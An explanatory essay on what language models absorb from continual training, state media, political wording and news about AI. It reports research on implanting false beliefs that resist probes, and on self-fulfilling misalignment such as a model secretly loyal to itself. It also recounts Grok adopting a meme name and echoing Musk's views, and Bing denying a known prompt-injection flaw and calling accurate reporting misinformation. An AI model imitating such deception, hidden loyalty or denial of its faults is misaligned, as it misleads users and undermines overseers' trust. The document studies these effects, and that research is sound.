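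Learning the news explains only part of the gains. On true-or-false questions, OLMo 2 7B improved by 16.7 percentage points for earlier events and 12.2 for later ones, so part of the improvement is unrelated to recency. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the last training text. Five of the six models improved on these too, by an average of 0.028 on a score that gives each answer option equal weight, compared with 0.043 on the ordinary questions about later events. They take this as evidence against mere memorization. It also suggests that much of the benefit comes from better background knowledge, or from getting better at this kind of question, rather than from having read about the particular event.

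After the update, every model's average accuracy on thirteen tests of general skills stayed within one percentage point of the original. Training on the 6 billion tokens of better text worked as well as training on the 40 billion tokens of less carefully chosen text, and performance levelled off within the first third of training. A developer can therefore run short updates on carefully chosen text. However, the best learning rate for absorbing news differed about tenfold from the best one for preserving general skills.

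The models kept most of the new knowledge through the first stage of assistant training. The second stage, training on preferred answers, reduced the gain in Llama 3.1 8B but increased it in OLMo 2 7B. Developers can't predict this from the text predictor's scores, so they need to test the finished assistant separately. All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

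### Room for new facts

Llama 3.2 1B learned the least. It also had the most original training for its size, up to 9 trillion tokens for about a billion parameters. Öncel and colleagues found that models with more original training per parameter generally gained less, but Llama 3.1 8B didn't fit this pattern, which is based on only six models.

Experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) suggest why. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. The researchers trained models of 6 million parameters on English text, then on Spanish. A model trained on only 20 tokens of English per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, a model was nearly full and couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, whatever the value of λ. Developers often train small models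 for a very long time because they are cheap to run, so these models may be the hardest to keep up to date.

When a model does have room, replaying its old training text prevents most forgetting. Companies rarely publish that text, so outsiders updating an open model usually have nothing to replay. Marek and colleagues had the model generate a substitute. Given only the marker that begins a document, Llama 3.2 1B produced text resembling its training data, such as the start of a medical trial report or an essay on Cinderella.

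They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and penalized any change in its predictions on the generated text. The model learned Verilog and kept almost all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replay also let them use a high learning rate, which speeds up training but normally causes more forgetting. Refining the timing of replay seems to matter less. *FOREVER* (2026), which times replay according to a forgetting curve, beat the strongest alternative by only about one point on a small Qwen model.

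Self-generated replay can preserve outdated facts when the new material is news. Marek and colleagues tested it with languages, mathematics and code, where the old knowledge stays correct. A model from 2024 that generates text about German politics will name Scholz as chancellor, and the penalty will then make that answer harder to update. A developer would have to remove outdated statements from the generated text, or give them dates.

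### How firmly a model holds a trained-in fact

These tests count correct answers, but a model can give a correct answer and drop it at the first objection. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models hold claims that researchers have given them. They say a model "believes" a claim if it treats the claim like something it learned in its original training. They used false claims to distinguish the new information from what the model already knew.

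They compared three ways of giving Llama 3.3 70B a false claim. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was to edit the weights that seem to store a fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, and Llama trains on them. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 such documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

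The 24 claims came in four kinds:

- Events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- False versions of events before the cutoff, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down the LIV league in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself with methane from the air.
- Blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

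To test generalization, Slocum and colleagues gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. A model trained to treat 450°F, instead of 350°F, as the normal temperature for baking cakes might have to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the prompted and the trained models mostly used the false claim, except when it was blatantly wrong. Editing the weights directly worked poorly.

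The difference between reading a false claim in a prompt and being trained on it appeared when the researchers challenged the models. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, but trained models mostly kept it, and some tried to convince the other model that it was wrong. Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken false claims trained into Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason before answering.

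The researchers also tested the models with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. A standard probe classified many of the false claims as true, whether the model had read them or trained on them. So the researchers tried a harder test on a smaller Llama model, training probes to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. These probes caught most of the false claims but missed all the trained-in events dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it.

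The false claims about later events had an advantage because the true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, were often surprising. Even the untrained model treated the false versions, in which these events hadn't happened, as likely. Training on false news also replaced some "I don't know" answers with errors. The untrained model declined to answer about half the open questions on these events because they came after its cutoff, while the trained model declined only a fifth.

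Ordinary news wouldn't usually have such a strong effect. These models were trained on 40,000 documents that all agreed about a single claim and made up half of their extra training text, whereas the roughly 40,000 Pravda articles in Common Crawl cover many subjects. The experiments show how firmly training can implant a false report in a model, but they don't show how many copies of the report that requires.

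### Facts that a model has only read

Safety researchers sometimes want to test how a model behaves when it believes something false, for example that nobody is testing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make models believe a fact in the prompt as deeply as one learned in training, without a separate training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B and other small models on documents about many invented facts, placing each fact in a special tag before its document. Then they put a new fact in the tag and checked whether the models treated it as their own knowledge.

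An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers met this standard. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65%, and after 10,000 it was 86%. In the harder tests, the trained models often came close to a model trained separately on each fact.

Facts dated after the cutoff were the exception in every test. Even these specially trained models tended to attribute such facts to the prompt rather than to their own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model has no earlier knowledge of the event, so it attributes the fact to the context that supplied it. They didn't test this separately, but it makes sense, because a model has learned a lot about Apple that it can connect to a false claim about the company's founding, and much less that it can connect to a claim about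 an election after the cutoff.

The difference between reading and training is therefore clearest with news. When a model reads a report about a recent event, its lack of earlier knowledge makes it easier to see that the information came from the report. When it trains on the same report, that lack means nothing in its weights contradicts the report, and Slocum and colleagues' probes couldn't distinguish what the model learned from real knowledge. A model that says "according to the article" is more useful than one that states the news as established fact, because the user can then check the article.

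Models also easily abandon facts given in the prompt when a user disputes them. Sutradhar and Roger gave the original model false statements in the tag and twice told it that reliable sources said otherwise. It still held the false statement at the end of only 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the specially trained model. Models trained separately on each fact did so even more often. When the news is true, a user who wrongly objects may therefore talk the model out of a correct report it has just read.

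Reading false statements can make a model stop accepting unrelated facts. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 open models a list of 100 made-up statements presented as true, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates. They then asked about real facts that the models had previously accepted, such as that Surat is in India. The models often stopped accepting more than half of these. Statements from well-known fiction, like the location of Bikini Bottom, generally had less effect. A hundred invented statements is an unusual prompt, and the next conversation starts without it, but a page full of false news could also make the rest of an answer less reliable.

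### Side effects of training on false reports

Models that hold a false fact tend to invent other claims to support it. In one test, Sutradhar and Roger gave a specially trained OLMo 2 model the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When the question cited Apple's history page, which gives Cupertino and 1976, the model explained the discrepancy by inventing a 2006 rebranding that had supposedly misled people about where the company began. In another case, a model dismissed the true account as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger note that models trained on a single false fact invent support in a similar way.

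A model's claim that a conflicting account is outdated is especially hard to dispute when the subject is news, because the claim is often correct. For example, a model updated in 2026 should consider a page outdated if it names Scholz as chancellor. But if the model has also learned a false report of a later resignation, it can dismiss accurate pages as outdated too, and a user who knows less about the subject may believe it.

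Training on false facts can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether 24 invented things, such as the Ondari River, and 24 matching real ones were real or fictional. The score was the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. The original model scored 0.938. Models trained on a single false fact averaged 0.620, while the model trained to accept facts from the tag scored 0.842.

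Almost all of this drop came from accepting invented things as real. The single-fact models gave them a 34% chance of being real, up from less than 1%, but remained just as confident about things that do exist. They also still recognized most famous fiction, such as Hogwarts. A model like this might be more likely to accept a question about a made-up politician or treaty.

It isn't clear how much of the effect comes from falsehood itself, because the comparison had no model trained on a single true but unfamiliar fact. Genuine news is also full of new names, so training on it might make a model more likely to accept names it has never seen. The better mixing and filtering in ordinary continual pretraining may limit any such effect, but Öncel and colleagues' tests of general skills weren't designed to detect it.

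Training on a narrow set of documents can also make a model raise their subject where it is irrelevant. Slocum and colleagues found that when they trained a model without the ordinary web pages and without a marker at the start of each synthetic document, it brought up the implanted claim in answers to unrelated questions. A developer who updates a model with a large batch of articles about one war or election risks a similar effect, whether or not the model's political leanings change.

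### What a false report costs

Correcting or blocking a web page keeps a false report out of later searches, but it doesn't change a model that was already trained on the report. The model can keep using the report, even in tasks that don't mention it.

In a hypothetical case, 2,000 people a day ask an AI about a false news story, and the publisher withdraws it after two days. If every answer relied on the published page, 4,000 people would get a false answer. If a developer trained a model on the story and kept it in service for six months, 9,000 people would get a false answer after the correction, even with only 50 people a day asking. Web search would correct some of these answers, unless the model dismissed the corrected page as outdated.

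The same effects are useful when a report is true. The model can use the report without a search, apply it to related questions and keep to it when a user wrongly objects. So the case for training on a report gets stronger as the report becomes more certain, and until then the model can find it by searching. Waiting also gives the developer fuller, corrected coverage to train on. The developer still has to check which version of a story the new text supports before releasing the update, because 40,000 articles that repeat the first version can outweigh the correction.

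## What does a model take from political texts besides facts?

A model can pick up a political slant from news articles even if every fact in them is correct. In one experiment, training a model on articles scripted by the Chinese state made its answers more favorable to China's government than training it on other Chinese news about the same subjects. Putting political books in a model's context also changes some of its stated opinions, but only while the text is there. It is less clear how much this matters in everyday use, because many studies measure a model's politics with questionnaires that few users would give a chatbot.

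### One event in two newspapers

Suppose that Norland, an invented country, closes its border crossing at Vell for 30 days, and two newspapers report it.

- The first writes: "The government has finally secured the border at Vell, where 300 illegal migrants crossed last week. Residents welcomed the 30-day closure."
- The second writes: "The government has needlessly shut Vell to asylum seekers for 30 days. Haulage firms expect to lose two million crowns a day."

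| What a text can pass on | First newspaper | Second newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The crossing is closed for 30 days | The crossing is closed for 30 days |
| A choice of what to mention | The 300 crossings and the residents' approval | The haulage firms' losses |
| A wording | "Illegal migrants", "secured" | "Asylum seekers", "shut" |
| A stance | The closure was overdue ("finally") | The closure was wrong ("needlessly") |

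Training treats these four things alike, because it makes the next token more likely whether that token is "30" or "illegal". If 900 of 1,000 articles about the closure use "illegal migrants" and 100 use "asylum seekers", a model that fits them well will use the first term about nine times out of ten in similar sentences, even if all 1,000 articles would pass a fact-check.

Russian and Ukrainian state media differ in the same ways. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted facts from about 269,000 articles by these outlets and sorted the facts by topic. The Russian outlets wrote in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia "annexed" it. Their choice of topics differed even more. Of 1,476 topics in the English articles, over 1,100 contained only facts from Russian outlets, including Libya's civil war and Edward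 Snowden's asylum. Much of this difference arose because the English collection had about 216,000 Russian articles and only about 4,000 Ukrainian ones. Even so, a model trained on these articles would learn about Libya's civil war only from the Russian outlets.

### Training on state media

A model can pick up a political stance from its training text. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave language models further training on partisan news and forum posts, and the models' measured political leanings shifted. These leanings also affected the hate speech and misinformation detectors that the researchers built on the models.

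Waight, Yang and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence since then in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and another 199,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Then they searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have left most of the copied text in the dataset.

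To find out what such text does to a model, they gave copies of Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, further training on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted,
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date,
- random Chinese web pages from neither group.

They gave each copy the usual assistant training in English, then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. They counted how often its answer was more favorable to the government than the original model's, which would be about 50% of the time if training had changed nothing. Training on 6,400 scripted articles raised that share to almost 80%. The other two sets also raised it, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on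 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country".

The two sets of news covered the same topics and dates, so different events can explain little of the gap between them. The scripted articles must have passed on something through their wording, their stance or their choice of details. However, the 80% is the share of answers that moved and doesn't measure how far they moved. The researchers also warn, in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. The same articles would probably have less effect if a developer mixed them into the original training.

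Nobody outside the companies can run this experiment on a commercial model, so Waight and colleagues compared such models' answers across languages. They put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and in English and had the answers translated into one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each question had been asked in, judged the answer to the Chinese version more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party produced a similar pattern in several commercial models.

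The researchers then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's press, the more favorable the models' answers about its government tended to be in its own language compared with English. Most of the models in the Nature paper are no longer in service. Good Authority reports that the researchers repeated the analyses with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and that the findings held.

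Language differences alone don't prove that state media caused the slant, since people may write more warmly about their own country without being told to. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region influences its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and that outsiders can hardly separate these effects. Waight and colleagues' comparison partly avoids this problem because it uses the same model in both languages. That comparison and the Llama experiment together make it likely that state media influences models, but the size of its influence on commercial models is unknown.

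### How a slant spreads to other subjects

Training a model on one subject can also affect its answers about others. In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow set of material from an earlier period made it behave as if it lived in that period.

A text can pass on a belief without stating it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained on first-person reactions to everyday situations. Afterwards the models chose the belief behind those reactions roughly 19 to 22 percentage points more often, even in kinds of statement that the training hadn't included. Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations didn't have this effect. The beliefs were about the self, not politics, but a reader can also infer a political view from the reactions in an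 angry column about the closure at Vell.

The spread may be partly predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often a trait appeared in answers on the subject of the training with how often it appeared on other subjects. The relationship was often a straight line once the rates were on a probit scale:

Φ⁻¹(p_other) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes about −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If a were −1 and b were 1, a trait that appeared in 84% of answers on the trained subject would appear in 50% of answers on another. If political slant follows the same rule, a developer could estimate a and b from earlier training runs and roughly predict an update's side effects before testing every subject.

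### Opinions that change with reading

A model's opinions can also change without any training. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six models read up to 80,000 words at a time by or about political and historical figures. Half the topics leaned conservative and half progressive. Before and after reading, each model chose whether to support or oppose 51 positions on issues such as gun control and abortion. To measure behavior, the researchers also gave each model tasks where choosing one tool or option over another implied a political position, and had GPT-5-mini judge which position it took. In a second version, the models searched the web for material themselves.

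| Model | Changed opinions after reading | Changed actions after reading | Changed opinions after web research | Changed actions after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
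| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 10.8% |

These percentages count changes in either direction, so they overstate how far the models moved towards what they read. GPT-5's stated opinions shifted by a net 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and 1.4 after progressive ones. It initially gave conservative answers to only 21.6% of the questions, so it had more room to move right than left.

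After reading, Gemini changed about twice as many actions as opinions, while GPT-5 changed fewer actions than opinions. Geng and colleagues therefore describe the match between opinions and actions as partial, although their abstract says that the two align. Asking a model for its opinion after it has read a long document doesn't reliably show whether its behavior has changed.

Conversations had a larger effect on some models, but they were about moral dilemmas and safety questions, so the results aren't directly comparable. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its actions. GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its positions when the other model used facts to persuade it. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed only 24.9% of its positions but 40.0% of its actions.

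The researchers also tested whether the shift came from particular passages by replacing up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic with a placeholder. With conservative texts chosen for this test, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers, about as many as when it read the complete text. Each figure is based on only 30 answers, and the remaining text was still conservative. But the result suggests that a text's general outlook can change a model's opinions on subjects the text hardly discusses.

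These shifts end with the conversation unless stored memory brings back some of the text. Nobody appears to have repeated the reading test with 2026 models. A related benchmark, *BeliefShift* (2026), tracks opinions over 68,160 sessions, and politics was the hardest subject for every model it tested.

A much shorter text can be enough to shift a model's position. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, about ten political issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, changing only the contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On a five-point scale, the models' positions differed by an average of 0.74 points depending on whose terms the question used. Changing the terms reversed which side the answer supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models, compared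 with 4.2% for the three closed ones. Questions that assumed one side's claims, for example that immigration strains public services, had a larger effect of 1.14 points. Part of that may just be agreement with the claim, since a person can accept that services are under strain and still favor immigration.

### What a questionnaire can show

Feng and colleagues measured political leanings with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. Each answer, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", counts toward either an economic score (left to right) or a social score (libertarian to authoritarian). The test's makers keep secret how much each answer counts, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) worked this out by submitting answers and recording the scores. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on an economic statement changes the economic score by 1.11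 points on average, while the same switch on a social statement changes the social score by only 0.47. A few changed answers about economics can therefore noticeably shift a model's economic score.

*Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) makes the more basic objection that forced choices limit what a model can express and don't resemble real conversations. *PoliticsBench* (2026) similarly objects that the Compass misses how a political stance appears in real situations, and tests models in long role-plays instead.

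The model may also adapt its answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six leading models the Compass and two sets of Pew Research Center questions, then changed only the identity of the person asking. It concludes that such audits partly measure sycophancy, the tendency to give people the answers they seem to want. A left-leaning score might then reflect answers tailored to a researcher's presumed preferences.

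Even a stable score may not predict how a model responds to a concrete proposal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested the same models on 67 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting guide, and on proposals from actual Swiss referendums. Models that looked progressive on the questionnaire were closer to the center on the referendums. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared answer formats more directly. In the open models, multiple-choice and free-text answers fell on the same side of an issue in 70.6% of matched cases, with a correlation of 0.58.

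These objections are strongest against using a score to describe a model's political position. A developer who wants to know whether an update has shifted that position can ask the old and new versions the same questions, so many of the distortions will affect both. The comparison can still mislead if the update changed how readily the model adapts to the asker. Open-ended answers to real users' questions, like those that Waight and colleagues tested, are a better guide to what people will see.

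### What developers do about it

Developers try to keep a learned stance out of answers by training and instructing models to be even-handed. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on "currently contested political topics". Claude doesn't have to deny having opinions, but it can decline to share them and fairly describe the existing positions instead. When a user asks for an argument for one side, Claude should make the best case that side's defenders would make and present it as theirs. It should end with opposing views or disputed evidence, even if it agrees with the position. It may also decline to give a one-word answer to a complicated political question.

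OpenAI's ChatGPT behaves similarly in at least some conversations. For example, it declined to tell NPR's West Virginia voter how to vote.

Anthropic's test of Sonnet 5.5, described earlier, suggests that instructions make a model acknowledge other points of view more often. But acknowledging the other side doesn't ensure that the rest of the answer is balanced. A model could give no opinion on the closure at Vell but still write "illegal migrants" throughout and leave out the haulage firms.

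Independent results for the two companies' smaller models are mixed. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the models the same questions after telling them that the user was liberal or conservative. The two sets of answers differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.83 to 1.48 for the open models. In multiple-choice questions, changing the contested terms reversed GPT-6 Luna's position in 20.9% of pairs but Haiku's in at most 0.9%. On the first attempt, Haiku also declined 17.9% of the questions that came with a description of the user, so it responds to political pressure partly by not answering. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed to give a usable answer more often when the description suggested a conservative user.

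A developer can also change what the model reads. Li, Haider and colleagues asked four older models which country owned each of 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries involved. When a model searched only state media from the country whose language the question was in, its answers varied widely between languages. They varied less when it searched state media from every country with a claim. With these mixed sources, the answers also matched Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of accuracy, less often, but for disputed borders that is only weak evidence that the answers got worse.

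### Changed norms and old ones

The rule about "currently contested" topics requires a model to know what people are arguing about now. A question settled at its training cutoff may since have become a major dispute, and an old dispute may have ended. Without newer text, the model could state one side of the new dispute as fact or give a long balanced account of something hardly anyone still argues about.

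A model can learn that a norm has changed without adopting it. Suppose Norland's interior ministry replaces "illegal migrant" with "irregular migrant" in its documents, and about half the newspapers do the same. Training text that names the speaker and the date would help the model learn this as a fact about who uses which words. But the model still has to choose a term for its own answers. It could give both terms at first and then use the one in current law, although the government that closed the border may have written that law. Some readers will object to any choice, so the developer should at least publish the rule it follows.

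Leaving the model on older text is also a choice, because that text contains the norms of its time. Models trained only on historical text are an extreme example. For *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), researchers trained models on Polish text from before 1918 and gave two of them the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". One produced the stock figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and the other invented population statistics in the style of a demographic study. A neutral opening produced only a birth notice. *TimeCapsule* (2026) reports that a model trained on texts from 1800 to 1875 retained that period's prejudices about empire and gender. *Chronologic* (2026) cautions that such models don't necessarily represent how people of the time thought, because the written record is a biased sample and the models may struggle to speak from any specific viewpoint.

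A model that is one or two years old has a much smaller version of this problem. Its developer might reasonably accept it in exchange for stable behavior, particularly if the newer text comes from a narrower range of sources. Li, Haider and colleagues found that editorially controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025, using the 2025 classification of outlets. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The latest jump came mostly from independent public broadcasters blocking web crawlers. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the effect on an English-language model may be small. In Uyghur, however, state media supplied 17.8% of all pages in the collection, more than half of them from controlled outlets.

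A view can therefore become more common in training data without becoming more common among the public. *TildeOpen LLM* gives this as a reason for extra filtering of Russian-language text on certain topics, arguing that the law suppresses other views on them. Such filtering also involves political judgment. A developer can check its effects by asking the old and updated models about the same events in each side's terms. If the updated model correctly reports the ministry's new wording but has also begun to defend the closure at Vell, the new text has changed the model's stance as well as its knowledge.

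## What does a model take from news about AI and about itself?

A model can treat news about AI, unlike news about an election, as a description of its own behavior. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 searched the web for its own surname and picked up an offensive meme. Training on texts about misbehaving AI has also made small models choose harmful actions more often in tests, although later training can weaken or reverse the effect. But a model that never sees such news can't accurately answer questions about its maker or its known faults.

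### How a report becomes a description

Unlike a report that Norland has closed its border, a report that AI assistants deceive their users is one a model can take as information about itself, because developers tell it that it is an AI assistant. The model can't check the report against its own past, because its weights hold no record of what it wrote in other conversations.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model's original training teaches it to continue text about many characters, including real people, film villains and earlier chatbots, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users see. If so, anything the training text says about AI assistants can affect how that character behaves.

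In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the training included no examples of it doing so.

Some invented numbers show how this could work with bad behavior. The chance that a model misbehaves in some situation is a sum over the characters it might continue as:

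P(misbehaves) = Σ P(character) · P(misbehaves | character)

Suppose a model responds as a helpful assistant 90% of the time and as a film villain 10% of the time, and that the assistant misbehaves in 5% of cases and the villain in 90%. The model then misbehaves in 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90% = 13.5% of cases. If new text raises the villain's share to 20%, the total rises to 22%, even though each character misbehaves as often as before. A page found by search could raise the villain's share in one conversation, while training could raise it in every conversation.

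Marks and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal. The model gave the goal as "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeovers. Because the researchers had introduced the idea of a secret goal, the answer isn't evidence that Claude had one, but it does suggest that a model draws on such writing when it has to fill in what an AI wants. In its summary, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is less sure how complete the theory is, or whether it will still hold as developers do more of the later training.

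### Grok looks itself up

On 15 July 2025, xAI explained two faults in Grok 4, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). One occurred when users asked the model for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The meme came from posts the chatbot had made a week earlier.

The other fault appeared when users asked "What do you think?" The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it was Grok 4, built by xAI. It then searched for what the company or its owner, Elon Musk, might have said on the topic, to match its answer to theirs. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), it searched X for his positions, especially on controversial subjects.

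A chatbot's surname is a data void. The surname doesn't exist, so there is no reliable page about it to outrank a joke in the search results. The model also made a separate error with each result by adopting the name from the meme and Musk's view as its own. It could have accurately reported that a meme gave it the name, or that Musk held the view.

xAI changed the system prompt, and Willison quotes an added line telling Grok that responses must come from "your independent analysis". That addresses the question about opinions, but a prompt can't list every odd question people will ask a chatbot about itself. A more general rule would be to answer such questions from the developer's own documentation and to attribute anything else to its source.

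### Bing rejects a report about Bing

Microsoft's Bing chatbot made the opposite mistake in February 2023, when it rejected a correct report. The news site Ars Technica had described how a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, used prompt injection to get the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Ars Technica (2023) recounts that a Reddit user then asked Bing whether it was vulnerable to such attacks, and it said no. When the user had it read an article about one, its replies became hostile and it eventually ended the conversation. Tech Newsday's *Bing Chat AI gives irrelevant replies to ArsTechnica Article* (2023) adds that the chatbot called the article "not accurate" and accused the publication of spreading misinformation.

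Bing had the article in its context, so missing information can't explain the denial. One possible explanation, based on the theory of characters, is that the conversation had come to resemble a scene in which someone confronts an AI with its weakness, and the model continued the scene. Nobody outside Microsoft could test this. Whatever the cause, Bing gave the user a false answer about its own security flaw.

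A month later, Bing wrongly reported that Google had shut down its rival chatbot, Bard. Willison (2023) traced the claim back through its sources. Bing cited a news article about a tweet, the tweet showed an answer from Bard that it had already closed, and that answer was based on a joke in an online forum. A chatbot's false statement about itself can become another chatbot's evidence in this way, especially when the question is whether a company has withdrawn a model, since people naturally ask chatbots this and publish the answers.

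### Adding and removing texts about AI

Some researchers suspect that training creates a similar loop. If most writing about AI describes systems that deceive and seize power, models that learn from it how an AI behaves may come to do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, goes against what the developer intends.

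Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of better text, and varied only the material about AI:

- One model received the ordinary text.
- For another, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI or mentioned sinister machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. It flagged 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the better text. Other documents took their place.
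- Two more models received the ordinary text plus about 1% of generated documents, including news articles, research papers and film plots. In one model's documents an AI chose the harmful action in a tempting situation, and in the other's it chose the right one.

They also tried adding such documents only at the end, in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens that was half generated documents and half replayed text.

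The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developer's goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 of the questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and had generated matching training documents for them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after all the models had the same assistant training.

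| Text about AI | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misbehaving AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
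| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of AI behaving well helped much more. In many of those examples, the AI considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it. A model that has read almost nothing about AI in such situations has no good or bad example to follow.

Before assistant training, text added at the end had the largest effect, and after it, the model given harmful examples was still worse than the ordinary one. An update on recent news also comes late in training, so this result should concern a developer planning one. But an ordinary update would contain far less of this material. If 1% of a 6-billion-token update described misbehaving AI, that would be 60 million tokens, about an eighth of the 500 million that Tice and colleagues used, and 1% of the training stage instead of half. They saw signs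 that less text might be enough, but didn't establish how little.

The model with harmful examples throughout its training fits the hypothesis poorly, because after assistant training it chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. If they are right, the stage of training at which a model sees AI news matters as well as the tone of the news.

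An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining*, posted on a forum for AI safety research, also reported that harmless further training on Python problems and multiple-choice questions moved models back towards their original rates of misaligned choices. The researchers withdrew this finding, writing that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves", after they repeated the test with far more data.

### Does the effect survive in larger models?

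Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far behind the leading ones, that they couldn't afford to train each version more than once, and that choosing between two options is a poor substitute for acting. The generated documents also closely matched the test, with an average of about 2,800 of each kind written around the scenario in each article question. The good examples also helped with textbook questions, which had no such documents, but the harmful ones helped only when they came late.

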